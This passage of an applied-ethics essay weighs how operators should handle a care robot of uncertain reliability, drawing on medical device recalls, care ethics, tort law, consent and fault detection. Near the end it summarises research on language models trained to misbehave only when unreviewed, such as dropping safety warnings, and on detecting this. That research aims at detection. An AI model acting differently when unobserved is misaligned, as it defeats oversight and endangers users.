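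The new test conditions also have to resemble those in which the fault appears. If the camera fails only in dim light, 149 lifts in a bright workshop are nearly useless. If all the lifts take place on a single afternoon with the same dummy and bed, they are closer to one test repeated than to 149 independent ones.

Testing is useful only if the result could change the decision. If the engineer already knew that the rate was 5%, more tests would achieve nothing, because restricted mode would remain the better choice. In the case with two possibilities, a perfect test would lead to full operation half the time, at an injury risk of 0.05% per night, and to restricted mode the other half, at 1%. The average risk would be 0.525%, which is 0.475 percentage points lower than if the robot always used restricted mode. Over 100 nights, that would prevent about half an injury on average, which would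 justify a day of testing with a dummy, but the benefit would be almost zero if a replacement robot were coming tomorrow.

### Planning for the worst plausible case

Sometimes nobody knows even a rough average. Suppose the manufacturer's engineer can say only that between 1% and 20% of lifts will injure the resident. At 20%, full operation carries a 10% risk of injury per night. A complete stop carries a 4% risk, and restricted mode reaches the same 4% only if she ignores everything the robot tells her. An operator who wants to limit the worst-case risk would choose restricted mode, because it is never riskier than a complete stop and may be much safer.

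Planning for the worst plausible case makes sense when the estimates are poor, the possible harm is permanent, and the cautious option has a limited and familiar downside. It makes less sense when people know from good data that the harm is rare, because they would give up real benefits to avoid it. Somebody can imagine a death under every option, so a worst case should count as plausible only if there is some reason to expect it, such as a known way for the part to fail.

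Critics of precaution object that it doesn't help an operator choose when both options may cause grave harm. An old woman can die if the robot drops her, or if it leaves her alone and she falls on her way to the toilet. A rule that forbids anything that might kill her therefore forbids both lifting her and leaving her alone.

This objection holds against any rule that examines one option at a time. It is weaker against a comparison of worst cases, because these usually differ in likelihood, severity or timing. When they differ in none of these ways, caution gives no reason to prefer either option. When they differ only in likelihood, people have to estimate probabilities, even if only crudely.

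Suspending a robot's lifting can cause harm that is harder to reverse than the suspension. An operator can resume lifting tomorrow, but the resident may break her hip tonight because the robot did not lift her. Suspending is therefore not a safe default, despite the common advice to choose whichever option people can reverse. Precaution is more useful as a reason to look for a third option, such as a spare machine or a carer who sleeps nearby. Two medical recalls show how doctors and regulators have made the same choice using real numbers.

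### Recalled defibrillators

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator sits under the skin of the chest and shocks the heart when it detects a dangerous rhythm. After a series of safety advisories in 2004 and 2005, doctors had to decide whether to replace devices that might fail, which meant another operation, or leave them in place and monitor them.

Gould and colleagues surveyed 17 Canadian centres for *Complications associated with implantable cardioverter-defibrillator replacement in response to device advisories* (2006). Of 2,915 patients with recalled devices, 533 had them replaced. During an average follow-up of 2.7 months, 43 of the 533 (8.1%) had complications. Thirty-one (5.8%) needed another operation, and two died after surgeons removed infected devices. The centres reported three malfunctions related to the advisories (0.1% of the 2,915 patients), none of which had clinical consequences.

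If the 533 devices would otherwise have failed at that rate, replacing them prevented about half a malfunction. The replacements also led to further surgery for 31 people and to two deaths.

The comparison understates the risk of leaving the devices in place. A defibrillator that can't deliver a shock may seem normal until the heart needs one, so three malfunctions is a minimum. The risk of failure would also have continued for the years the devices stayed in place. Doctors seem to have concentrated on patients who depended on the device, for whom a single failure could be fatal: 66% had it because of an earlier life-threatening rhythm, and 45% had already received a shock they needed.

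The complications were not just a short-term effect. Gould, Gula and colleagues (2008), in *Outcome of advisory implantable cardioverter-defibrillator replacement*, followed 451 replacements at 12 centres for about a year and found complications in 9.1%, further operations in 5.9%, and two deaths, probably the same two. Patients who had already had several operations at the same site did worse.

In *Management of recalled pacemakers and implantable cardioverter-defibrillators* (2006), Amin, Ellenbogen and two colleagues modelled how high a device's failure rate must be before immediate replacement saves more lives than continued monitoring. They found that a rate above 0.3% usually justifies replacement for patients who depend on a pacemaker. For most patients with defibrillators, the rate has to reach about 3%. When a pacemaker treats a condition that isn't life-threatening, most advisories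 don't justify replacement.

A simplified version of the model explains the tenfold difference. Replacement saves lives if f × d > m, where f is the chance that the device fails, d is the chance that a failure kills the patient and m is the chance that the operation does. A patient who depends on a pacemaker needs it all the time, so d is high. A defibrillator is needed only when a dangerous rhythm occurs, which may not happen for years, so d is lower and f has to be higher to justify the same operation. When the risk of a fatal rhythm approaches 20% a year, d rises and the model's threshold for defibrillators falls to about 1%.

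The frequency of need, p, matters for the heart patient, although it did not for the resident. Her injuries happen only on nights when she has to get up, whichever option the operator chooses, so p affects every option equally. The heart patient faces the risk of surgery whether or not his heart ever needs a shock. Withdrawing a care robot can also create a risk that doesn't depend on need if it means moving the person to a nursing home, which may upset or disorient her even if she would not have needed a lift that week.

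If the 0.1% in the Canadian survey was close to the true failure rate, the model would not have supported most of those replacements. Ellenbogen similarly concluded in VCU News (2006) that replacing a device often carries more risk than continuing to monitor it. Doctors at the time had no common standard. Patient Care Online cites a 2006 European survey in which physicians replaced more than 30% of devices under advisory overall, but individual physicians' rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

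Later figures for complications vary. FDAnews' *Crucial to Informed Consent* (2006) reports major complications in 1.24% of replacements at a single centre, which would lower the threshold for patients treated there. *Incidence and Predictors of Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Therapies After Generator Replacement*, a pooled analysis of 31,640 patients, found procedural complications in about 6%. In *Device-Related Complications in Transvenous Versus Subcutaneous Defibrillator Therapy During Long-Term Follow-Up*, a recent trial, four complications directly followed 199 replacements of a newer type of defibrillator with no wires inside the heart.

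That newer type has also had an advisory, because some of its batteries run down early. *Incidence of premature battery depletion in subcutaneous cardioverter-defibrillator patients* found early depletion in 3.5% of potentially affected devices over about four years. This is well above the rate in the Canadian survey, but doctors may be able to spot a weakening battery at a check-up and replace only the devices that need it.

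Nobody seems to have directly tested whether replacing a recalled defibrillator wire that still works is safer than waiting. *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads*, a review of recalls of these wires, which connect the device to the heart, found no studies that compared the two.

### Recalled breathing machines

On 14 June 2021, Philips (2021) announced a recall of several models of breathing machine because the foam that muffled their noise could break down, and users might inhale particles or chemicals from it. People depend on some of these machines much more than others. A ventilator assists a patient's breathing or takes it over, and some patients would die without one. A CPAP machine treats sleep apnoea, in which breathing is repeatedly blocked during sleep, by blowing air through a mask to keep the airway open. A BiPAP machine works similarly but uses two levels of pressure.

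Philips' *Medical Device Field Safety Notice (Outside of U.S.)* gave different advice for devices that contained the same foam. It told people with CPAP and BiPAP machines to stop using them and consult a doctor, but it told people on life-sustaining ventilators not to stop or change their treatment before consulting a doctor.

The need for a ventilator is constant, and stopping one without a substitute may be fatal within minutes. The FDA's *Certain Philips Respironics Ventilators, BiPAP, and CPAP Machines Recalled* (2021) also noted that other ventilators might be scarce or unavailable. The possible risk of cancer years later is much smaller than the risk of stopping, even under pessimistic assumptions about the foam.

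Sleep apnoea was a harder case, and the authorities disagreed. The FDA told users of CPAP and BiPAP machines to decide with their doctor what to do, and listed both stopping and continuing among the options. Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), told them not to stop without medical advice, because stopping suddenly could harm them immediately (TGA, *Philips recall action for CPAP, Bi-Level PAP devices and mechanical ventilators*). In November 2021, the FDA recommended that Philips withdraw its advice to stop immediately, and Philips did so (CHEST, *Philips updates patient guidance for recalled BiPAP/CPAP machines*, 2021).

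Philips had little evidence when it decided on the recall. In 2020 the company had received about 1,300 complaints, and eleven patients had symptoms that needed treatment, but none had died or gone to hospital, according to *Veterans Health Administration response to 2021 recall of Philips Respironics devices*, a case study. Philips' *Explained* describes the recall as based on a "reasonable worst-case scenario", because the company did not want to wait for more definitive tests. Assuming the worst about the foam was defensible, but Philips made a mistake by not also considering the worst that could happen to patients who lost treatment, since many people with sleep apnoea had no other machine.

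An extra filter was a partial remedy for ventilators. It could catch foam particles but not the chemicals, and it could restrict airflow enough that the ventilator no longer supported the patient properly. The FDA's *Recommendations for Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines* advises ventilator users to discuss a filter with their doctor and tells CPAP and BiPAP users not to add one. A restricted mode for a care robot needs the same scrutiny, since a slower lift, for example, keeps the person in the air longer.

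Many patients did not follow the advice to continue. *Philips recall cut CPAP use despite TGA advice* (O'Rourke, 2026) reports on 368 patients at an Australian hospital who could not afford to buy or hire another machine. In the six months after the TGA's notice, 76% used their machine less, and average use fell from 5.56 to 4.23 hours a night. Those who cut back tended to have milder disease, so some may have weighed the risks sensibly.

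Robbins, Epstein and colleagues surveyed 136 clinicians in the United States in 2022 for *Quantifying the impact of the Philips recall on patients with sleep apnea*. About 62% said they had recommended continuing with a recalled machine, and 9% had encouraged patients to stop. The clinicians estimated that 26.5% of patients stopped anyway. Patients most often first heard of the recall from the news. An estimate of the harm of stopping should account for people who stop when they hear the announcement, since they may never read the advice that comes with it.

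The danger from the foam is still disputed. The FDA's *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines* counts more than 116,000 reports between April 2021 and September 2023, including 561 reports of deaths. In the ten years before that, Philips had filed only 30 reports, none involving an injury or death. Publicity probably explains much of the increase, and these reports have the same limits as those about surgical robots.

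Philips concluded from its own tests that the sleep machines were unlikely to cause appreciable harm. The FDA's *CDRH Provides Update on Philips June 2021 Recall and Maintains Recommendations* (2023) called those tests inadequate and asked for more. Philips' *Respironics field action information for Investor Relations* notes that the company received the FDA's feedback on the testing but does not describe it.

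Studies of patients are more reassuring. Philips' *Voluntary Recall Information* summarises one from Ontario that followed 6,903 people for an average of 7.5 years. Cancer rates did not differ significantly between users of Philips machines and users of other brands. Philips also cites a French study that found no increased risk of cancer with sustained use. However, the company chose which studies to present, and cancers can take longer than 7.5 years to appear.

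The harm of stopping is no better established. *Relationship Between CPAP Termination and All-Cause Mortality* (Pépin, Bailly and colleagues, 2022) examined French insurance data on people who had recently started treatment. Among 88,007 users, those who continued through the first year died at 0.61 times the rate of those who stopped, according to HealthDay's *Continued CPAP Use Cuts Risk of Death*. But people who keep up a tiresome treatment often look after themselves in other ways, and Pépin and colleagues acknowledge that randomised trials have found no effect on mortality. A US government review of 47 studies also found that the evidence mostly did not support long-term benefits, according to MedTech Dive.

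So for a typical person with sleep apnoea, both risks may be small, and nobody can say with confidence which is larger. Leaving the choice to patients and doctors was reasonable. Someone who falls asleep at the wheel without treatment has a strong reason to continue, while someone with mild symptoms can more easily wait for a new machine.

Philips says it has now dealt with 99% of the sleep machines for which it has the necessary details, but work on the ventilators continues. The people for whom stopping was most dangerous have therefore been among the last to get a replacement or repair, and any risk from the foam has grown during the long wait. In December 2022, the FDA also warned of a new danger in certain repaired ventilators, where the replacement foam could come loose and block the flow of air.

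## What is owed to a dependent person while reliability is uncertain?

Comparing expected harms can show which option is least likely to hurt the resident tonight, but it leaves out other things people owe her. An operator could choose the safest option and still wrong her, for example by hiding the camera fault from her family or by having dismissed her night carer a year earlier. The operator has duties not to injure her, not to abandon her, to care for her competently, to tell the truth about the robot's reliability and to respect her choices. These duties can conflict when nobody knows how reliable the robot is.

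### Injuring and abandoning

The duty not to injure the resident is a reason to stop the robot from lifting her while its camera misjudges distances, but the duty not to abandon her is a reason to keep it on. Many people believe that injuring someone is worse than failing to help her, which would favour switching the robot off. That belief is most convincing when the person is a stranger, as when a driver passes an accident without stopping. But the operator put the robot in the resident's flat and arranged her nights around it. If the operator switches it off and she falls on the way to the toilet, the operator has taken away help she was relying on.

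The two duties conflict less than they seem to. To avoid abandoning her, the operator has to make sure that her need is met, whether by the robot or by someone else. If the robot switches to restricted mode and the carer comes, nobody has abandoned her. But the operator may already have abandoned her if the robot goes on lifting her badly because there is no one to send. If the problem arises halfway through a lift, the robot can best fulfil both duties by moving her to whichever supported position it can reach most safely.

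### Duties that nobody agreed to

Goodin (1985), in *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities*, traces special duties to the other person's vulnerability, whereas people usually trace them to a promise or a contract. Parents, for example, owe a great deal to a child who never made an agreement with them.

*Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) explains the account of vulnerability in Robert Goodin's book *Protecting the Vulnerable*. Goodin holds that people are vulnerable when their interests can be harmed, and that they are always vulnerable to someone in particular and in some particular respect. The more a person's choices can affect someone else's interests, the greater her responsibility to protect them. He also warns of exploitation when one side controls something that the other needs and can't get elsewhere.

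At two in the morning, the resident is vulnerable to the operator, which decides whether to send a carer, and to the manufacturer if its engineers can disable lifting remotely. The manufacturer may have no contract with her and may not know who she is, but on Goodin's account it still owes her protection because its decision affects whether she is hurt. A neighbour with a key would also owe her something once he knew she was in trouble and he could reach her first.

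Critics object to how far this argument reaches. In *Defending the Welfare State* (Obler and Goodin, 1986), Obler denies that duties to needy strangers come from the same source as duties to family. This matters less for the resident, since the operator is hardly a stranger to her. The philosopher Eva Kittay's objection is more relevant. She thinks that how someone became vulnerable helps determine who is responsible and what they should do, while Goodin thinks it makes no difference. Rogers and colleagues agree with Kittay.

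Suppose the neighbour and the operator's manager could both reach the woman's flat in five minutes, and the manager had dismissed her night carer to save money. Goodin's principle gives both a reason to go. The neighbour can go home once the woman is safe, but the manager should also find her another night carer. Goodin's argument better explains why somebody must act tonight, whoever is to blame, and Kittay's better explains who must fix the problem afterwards.

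### Taking charge of someone's safety

Common-law courts generally don't require people to rescue strangers, but they may impose a duty on someone who has undertaken to protect another person. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US common law by the American Law Institute, sets out this doctrine in three sections. Courts can choose whether to adopt them.

- Section 323 covers people who undertake, for payment or for free, to provide services that they should recognise as necessary for someone's protection. They are liable for physical harm caused by a lack of reasonable care if their carelessness increased the risk, or if the harm came from the person's reliance on them.
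- Section 324 covers people who take charge of someone helpless when they had no duty to do so. They must take reasonable care of her while she is in their charge. They are also liable for bodily harm if they stop helping and leave her in a worse position than when they took charge.
- Section 324A covers services provided to one party that are necessary to protect another. A company that monitors robots for a care home could be liable to a resident if its carelessness increased her risk, if it had taken over a duty the home owed her, or if she or the home relied on it and she was harmed as a result.

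None of this requires a helper to continue forever. The Restatement's commentary describes a rescuer who pulls a man out of a trench full of poisonous gas. The rescuer doesn't have to pay for the man's hospital treatment, but can't throw him back into the trench or leave him lying in the street where a car may hit him. Similarly, an operator may end its service, but not while the robot is holding the resident in the air.

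*Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955) is a closer parallel to silent failure. A tug had run aground, and its owners blamed a Coast Guard lighthouse whose light had gone out. The US Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse, but once it had led sailors to rely on the light, it had to take due care to keep it working, to discover any failure, and to repair the light or warn that it was out. An operator whose robot listens for falls is in much the same position, since a resident can't tell whether the alarm works until she needs it.

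The rule against leaving someone worse off gives little protection to a person who had no help before the robot came. The later Restatement (Third) partly fills this gap. If the person seems to be in imminent danger of serious physical harm, the helper must take reasonable care to address that danger before leaving. This duty would cover a resident stranded on the edge of her bed, but not the months of poor care that might follow.

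### When a machine replaces a person

An operator owes a resident more when it replaces her human help with a machine, and each of these approaches gives a reason. It owes more on Goodin's account because dismissing her night carer makes her more vulnerable to its choices, and on Kittay's because it caused that vulnerability. Under section 324, the operator has left her worse off if she had a carer when it took charge and has nobody after it withdraws the robot. A care home already has duties to its residents, so the doctrine probably adds more to the duties of monitoring companies and of charities that offer free services, as NEDA did with its helpline and Tessa.

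Stricter duties might discourage operators from offering robots to people who have nobody else, such as someone with no night carer. The extra duty should therefore depend on how much help the operator removed. An operator that adds a robot where there was no help owes reasonable care, honest information and notice before withdrawing it. An operator that dismisses a carer to make room for the robot should also be able to bring a carer back at short notice. Barcelona placed its robots without replacing existing services, so its extra duty is smaller than NEDA's was when NEDA closed its helpline.

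### Care has to work

An operator may sincerely worry about the resident and still fail her. In *Creating Caring Institutions*, the political theorist Joan Tronto (2010) treats good intentions as only the beginning of care. She describes four phases: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and checking how well the work met the need. *Applying the Ethics of Care to Your Nursing Practice* (Lachman, 2012) lists the matching qualities for nurses as attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness.

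According to *Care Ethics and the Future of Work*, requiring competence keeps "unhelpful charity and inactive sentiment" from counting as care. *Gerontechnologies, ethics, and care phases* retells Tronto's example of a government that sees that children need better mathematics teaching and appoints new teachers, but picks incapable ones or gives them too few resources. The government has noticed the need and accepted responsibility, but the children still don't learn mathematics.

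The same article applies this to alarm bracelets for older people at risk of falling. If the wearer can't remember how to use the bracelet, her carers may wrongly believe they have dealt with the risk. Restricted mode could mislead carers in the same way if the resident forgets the instruction to stay in bed and the operator's record shows only that the robot gave it.

The people who assign the work also have a duty to make sure it is done competently. Lachman argues that a nurse whose pain treatment is ineffective won't seem caring to the patient, even if the hospital's protocols are the cause, and that administrators must provide training and protocols that work. Similarly, an operator that assigns lifting to a robot must provide one that can lift. Clumsy care can still have value. A daughter who strains to lift her mother may do it badly, but without her help her mother might spend the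 night on the floor, though the daughter's effort doesn't excuse an agency that knew she couldn't manage.

Whether a lift is competent depends on what it is for. In *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) describe lifting in two ways. It is a means of moving a patient safely into a wheelchair, at a suitable angle, speed and force. It is also a moment when the patient is exposed and learns whether she can trust her carer, which later affects whether she is honest about her symptoms and takes her medicine. They think it is permissible to give a robot at least the physical part of the task. A bad camera directly impairs that part, but it may also destroy the resident's trust, and she may then refuse to be lifted even by a repaired robot.

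Checking the result is harder when the person has dementia. *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability* notes that carers should judge care partly by the recipient's response, but the resident may have forgotten the night by morning, so someone would have to look for bruises and wet sheets as well as ask her. Calm is also poor evidence that she was cared for well. Kimani (2026), in *Care ethics and the transformation of care*, imagines a robot that soothes an agitated person with dementia, and argues that her calm hides the loss of a human carer's attention. A robot in restricted mode could use a soothing voice to keep the resident quiet while she still needs the toilet.

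### The impaired clinician

Medicine has long had to deal with carers who become unreliable while people depend on them. Under the American Medical Association's Code of Medical Ethics, doctors should intervene promptly when a colleague is impaired, so that he stops practising and gets help, and should report him where necessary. Under the same code, a doctor who ends a relationship with a patient should give enough notice for the patient to find another doctor, and should help with the transfer when appropriate. Together, these rules protect patients from the impaired doctor without leaving them untreated.

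A visiting carer who sees the robot's arm miss the bed should report it without waiting for proof of a fault. If the operator then suspends lifting, it should arrange for someone else to lift the resident, just as a surgeon's colleagues would make sure someone finished the operation if he fell ill partway through.

The analogy with an impaired doctor fails partly because a doctor has a livelihood and a reputation, which entitle him to a fair hearing, treatment and often a route back to work. The robot has none of these interests, so people can suspend it on weaker evidence without being unfair to it. They still have to consider the resident's need for care, and they should remember that the operator and manufacturer may have a financial motive to delay a suspension.

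Secondly, one software fault can affect thousands of robots on the same night, whereas an impaired doctor endangers only his own patients. Suppose 10,000 residents had the same faulty robot and the same invented risks as the woman in the flat. Full operation would cause about 250 injuries a night and a complete stop about 400. Restricted mode would cause only about 100, but carers would have 5,000 calls to answer. An agency that can reach one flat in 40 minutes can't reach thousands that quickly. The manufacturer therefore has a duty, which no single doctor has, to make sure that a mass suspension doesn't overwhelm the people who are supposed to take over.

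Finally, a doctor who is blamed can apologise, lose his licence or change how he works, but punishing the robot would achieve nothing. Kimani warns that the nearest person may be blamed instead, and borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system's failures. In the resident's case, that could easily be the carer who arrives after 40 minutes and finds her on the floor. He is responsible for what he did once he was called, but the people who chose the robot, the staffing and the repair schedule are responsible for much of the rest.

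### Can the robot itself have duties?

Some philosophers think that a care robot needs a kind of moral agency. Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, argues that a robot can help someone live independently only if people don't have to supervise it constantly. An unsupervised robot will face moral decisions, so designers must give it some ability to make them. She compares such a robot with a chess program, which chooses moves that its programmers never specified. One of her examples is the Utilibot, a proposed home robot that would monitor its user's vital signs and choose the action likely to benefit the user most.

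The German Ethics Council's *Robotics for Good Care* (2020) takes the opposite view, that only persons are moral agents. A robot may find an unexpected way to reach a goal, but it can't responsibly choose the goal. The Council adds that this ability would be undesirable even if engineers could build it, because the robot might adopt dangerous goals.

Misselhorn agrees that these robots can't bear responsibility, which narrows the disagreement. She calls them moral agents only in a functional sense, because they process information about moral norms but have no consciousness or free will. A stronger case for machine duties would be that anything able to recognise a reason and act on it can have obligations, even if it isn't conscious. A robot that doesn't lift someone because two sensors give conflicting readings does something like this. But a smoke alarm also responds to danger, and few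 people think it has a duty to ring.

The operator and manufacturer can know what they must do without settling whether the robot has duties. Their own duties come from their choices, such as what they sold and whom they dismissed, which don't depend on what the robot turns out to be. If the robot did have duties, theirs would remain, just as a hospital owes its patients care even though each surgeon does too, and if it has none, they are the only ones left to repair the camera. The German Ethics Council asks that responsibilities be clearly identifiable so that they don't erode when many people and machines share a task.

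### Is poor care better than none?

The case for keeping an unreliable caregiver is simple when the person has no other care. If the robot makes her safer or more comfortable than she would be alone, withdrawing it for falling short of a proper standard hurts the person the standard is meant to protect. The adults Vecchione and colleagues interviewed gave a similar argument for continuing to use chatbots they knew were risky.

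But the institutions that make this argument may have caused the lack of alternatives. Kimani argues that staff shortages and cost constraints make robotic care look necessary as well as convenient. Deusdad (2024), in *Ethical implications in using robots among older adults living with dementia*, says that an ageing population can't be the only justification for such robots. She adds that richer people will be able to choose between human and technological care while poorer people won't. If an agency dismisses its night carers and then defends using a faulty robot by saying it has none, it is using its own decision as an excuse.

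"Better than nothing" is also a very low standard. With the invented figures, even a robot that injured the resident in 7% of lifts would meet it, because she injures herself slightly more often when she gets up alone. Tronto makes a similar point about markets, where competition can show that one provider is better than another but not that either is good enough.

These replies have limits. Knowing who caused the shortage doesn't give the resident a carer at night, and withdrawing the robot to punish the operator would mostly harm the resident. Some operators are not to blame. Brenda Marquis could not recruit enough home care in New Hampshire. The German Ethics Council reports that Germany was already short of nursing staff, with about 3.4 million people receiving care in 2017, and that forecasters expected the shortage to get worse.

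The argument that there is no better alternative weakens the longer the operator relies on it. Tonight, the operator's only options are those it can arrange before the resident needs to get up. If a lift by the faulty robot is the least dangerous of them, the operator is justified in using it, provided that it is also trying to get her something better. Over several months, it can repair the camera, hire a night carer, borrow another robot or ask the local authority for help. If it has done none of these, the lack of an alternative is increasingly the result of its own choices.

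An operator that lets the robot continue for one night should therefore not assume it may continue for the next ninety. By then the faulty robot has become her ordinary care, and the operator should judge it by the standard for ordinary care. The operator should be able to show what it has tried and why that failed.

In a remote village, a genuine search for another caregiver may find nobody. It could then be right to keep using the robot for months, but that would not make its care adequate. The remaining duty may belong to the public. Goodin argues that the welfare state is a good way to meet responsibilities of this kind.

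### Telling her the truth

The operator must not let the resident or her family believe that the robot is reliable if the operator has reason to doubt it. They need to know what has gone wrong, what the robot can still do, who will help instead and how soon that help can arrive. If nobody knows how often the camera fails, the operator should say so. It would be misleading to quote an engineer's guess of a 5% injury rate, even if the guess later proved correct.

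A robot's manner can also mislead. In *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots*, Tamir (2025) describes how designers make robots more human-like so that people will trust them and comply with their care, and warns that people may then overestimate what the robots can do. Some of the ethicists Tamir discusses accept mild deception if it benefits the person. Such deception is much harder to defend in a robot giving physical care than in a companion robot. If the robot says "I've got you" when it can't tell from its camera where the person is, she may believe it and relax her grip on the bed rail.

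Telling the truth can conflict with keeping the resident safe. If the robot told her at night that it might drop her, she could panic and try to get up alone. After the Philips recall, many patients cut down or stopped treatment despite advice to continue. If a carer is coming, the robot can say, "I can't lift you tonight, but a carer is coming." This is honest and tells her what she needs to know without giving a failure rate. Her family or surrogate should get the full account, and so should she, at a time of day when she can follow it.

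### What consent can permit

Adults have the right to take risks with their own bodies, and they don't lose it by growing old. Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, rank autonomy above safety for older people who have the mental capacity to decide for themselves, and defend their right to make their own mistakes. So if a woman with full capacity knows that a robot may bruise her and still prefers it to a 40-minute wait in wet sheets, the operator should take her preference very seriously.

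To make that choice, she needs to know what could happen to her, how likely it is as far as anyone knows, and what the alternatives are. She doesn't need to understand depth cameras. *Aging 4.0?* (Schicktanz and Schweda, 2021) describes informed consent as a voluntary and deliberate decision based on adequate information, and calls for only as much technical knowledge as a person needs for control. Public attitudes to robots in general are no substitute for her consent. In a survey that the German Ethics Council cites, 65% approved of a robot helping people up after a fall and half approved of one helping them at the toilet, but the question was about a hypothetical, technically mature robot.

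Consent of this kind can permit the operator to expose her to a known risk for her own benefit, for a limited time and until she changes her mind. It can't permit much more than that:

- It doesn't cover a silent failure that nobody has discovered. At most she can accept that such failures are possible.
- It doesn't cover other people, such as a visiting grandchild or a carer working beside the robot.
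- It doesn't release the operator from repairing the fault or looking for better care.
- It is weak evidence of what she wants if the only alternative was no care at all. She may have agreed because she had to.

Dementia makes this more difficult, but a diagnosis doesn't by itself show that someone can't decide. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 in England and Wales, a person has the capacity to make a decision if they can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate their decision. Retaining it briefly can be enough. The resident might therefore be able to decide at eight in the evening whether she wants the robot to lift her that night, even if she has forgotten the conversation by two.

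Deusdad lists advance directives, in which people record their wishes for a time when they can no longer decide, among the issues to address before using robots in dementia care. Suppose the resident once wrote that she would rather have a robot than a stranger help her to the toilet. This shows her surrogate how much she values privacy. But she was probably imagining a robot that worked, so it doesn't show that she would accept one with a faulty camera. The surrogate can use her values to judge the new risk, but should not treat the directive as consent to it.

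How the resident responds at the time also matters. Tronto considers it a warning sign when an institution excludes people from judging their own care because they lack expertise, and Rogers and colleagues want protection to involve vulnerable people's own agency as far as possible. If the resident pushes the robot's arm away, she may be frightened or in pain, or she may have noticed that the arm is in the wrong place. A robot that can't reliably judge distance should not lift someone who is resisting, even if her surrogate agreed to the lift that afternoon.

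## How can impairment be detected, and can the system judge itself?

An operator can detect impairment through the robot's tests of its own parts, a second sensor, records of its inputs and results, repeated testing, and reports from the people around it. The first sign of a faulty camera may be a resident pushing the robot's arm away, but the operator would want to know before the arm reaches her. Each source misses some kinds of impairment, so the operator needs several that don't all miss the same fault.

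### Self-tests and second sensors

When a robot starts up, its software can check the battery voltage, the current each motor draws and whether the camera is sending pictures. These quick tests find parts that have failed, such as a burned-out motor, but they are much worse at finding parts that still run but give wrong results. A camera whose lens has been knocked out of place would probably pass because it still sends pictures. Self-tests can also miss intermittent faults, and none of them can detect a change in the resident.

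A second sensor can reveal wrong readings. If the camera measures 40 centimetres to the edge of the bed and the arm touches it after 30, one of the two measurements is wrong, but the robot may be unable to tell which. With a third sensor, it can trust the two that agree, unless the same conditions can mislead both. Two cameras of the same type may both misread a plain white sheet in a dim room, and may even agree on the wrong distance. A touch sensor doesn't depend on light, so it would be a better check on the camera than a second camera, although it detects the resident only once the arm has reached her.

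The monitoring equipment can fail too. Eide and Holt warn that false signals could force a dangerous stop or hide real drift. They want redundant monitors that verify one another, and a separate check for oddities in the monitoring data.

### Inputs and outcomes

An operator can compare the conditions a robot works in, such as the room's lighting or the person's weight, with those its manufacturer tested. This can give a warning before anyone is hurt, without anyone having to judge whether each lift went well. But unusual conditions may be harmless, and the comparison won't detect a software update that breaks the lifting routine, because the conditions stay the same.

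Outcomes such as falls, abandoned lifts and missed tablets are more direct evidence, but they arrive late and the serious ones are rare. People can also hide failures unintentionally by correcting them. If a visiting carer notices that the robot skipped the evening tablets and gives them herself, the record shows only that the resident took her medicine.

Hospitals have had a similar problem with the Epic Sepsis Model, software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 adults in which the software correctly identified the high-risk patient 87% of the time. That figure counts scores from the whole hospital stay, including those produced after doctors may already have suspected sepsis and ordered tests. These later scores may reflect the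 doctors' suspicions, as shown in the patient's records. If so, the software would look accurate even if it gave doctors little new information.

### Repeated tests

Regular re-testing can reveal a slow decline that nobody notices from day to day. It misses faults that develop between tests or appear only in conditions the test doesn't reproduce. Test results from one place may also not hold in another. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the same software performs differently from one hospital to another.

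Conversational systems are especially hard to re-test, because a small change in wording can produce a very different answer. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five language models to misbehave only when their instructions indicated that nobody was reviewing the answers. One of them stopped warning users about obvious dangers under that condition. The researchers tried to provoke the hidden behaviour with ten standard methods, collecting 100 answers from each model for each method, but the faulty models showed the behaviour at rates indistinguishable from those of healthy control models.

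The researchers had more success when they trained the models further on open examples of the bad behaviour, but changed only a small fraction of each model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. Models that already had the behaviour learned to show it everywhere faster than the controls did. An inspector could use this method without knowing what triggers the behaviour, but would need to suspect it and have permission to train a copy of the model. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic inspection. They planted these faults, so the experiment can't show how common such faults are in products. But a conversational caregiver could clearly pass a supervised test and still fail a user who is alone with it at night.

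### Reports from people, and the Michigan sepsis alert

Staff and residents notice problems that nobody thought to measure. But they can't report a silent failure until it has consequences, and a resident with dementia may forget what happened or blame herself. Reports also don't help if the operator dismisses them, as NEDA at first did with the complaint about Tessa. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) recommend making it easy for hospital staff to raise concerns about AI, acknowledging those concerns, and telling staff what has been done about them.

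Finlayson and colleagues' main example is a case of drift at the University of Michigan's hospital. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the hospital turned off the alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model after nurses reported too many of them. One of the colleagues chaired the committee that made the decision. They explain that the patients had changed during the pandemic, which altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the software was giving spurious alerts even though it had not broken down.

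Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked the nurses' complaints against hospital data. Three weeks before their first COVID-19 cases, the hospitals had a combined 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after, the number of patients had fallen by 35% to 6,634, while alerts had risen by 43% to 1,363 a day.

The combined figures showed the rise a week earlier, at 1,042 alerts a day. A weekly count might have warned the hospitals before the nurses lost patience, without anyone having to check which alerts were correct. A care agency could similarly count how often its robots retry a lift. But a count doesn't show why the number changed. The hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, but Wong and colleagues did not test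 the software's accuracy.

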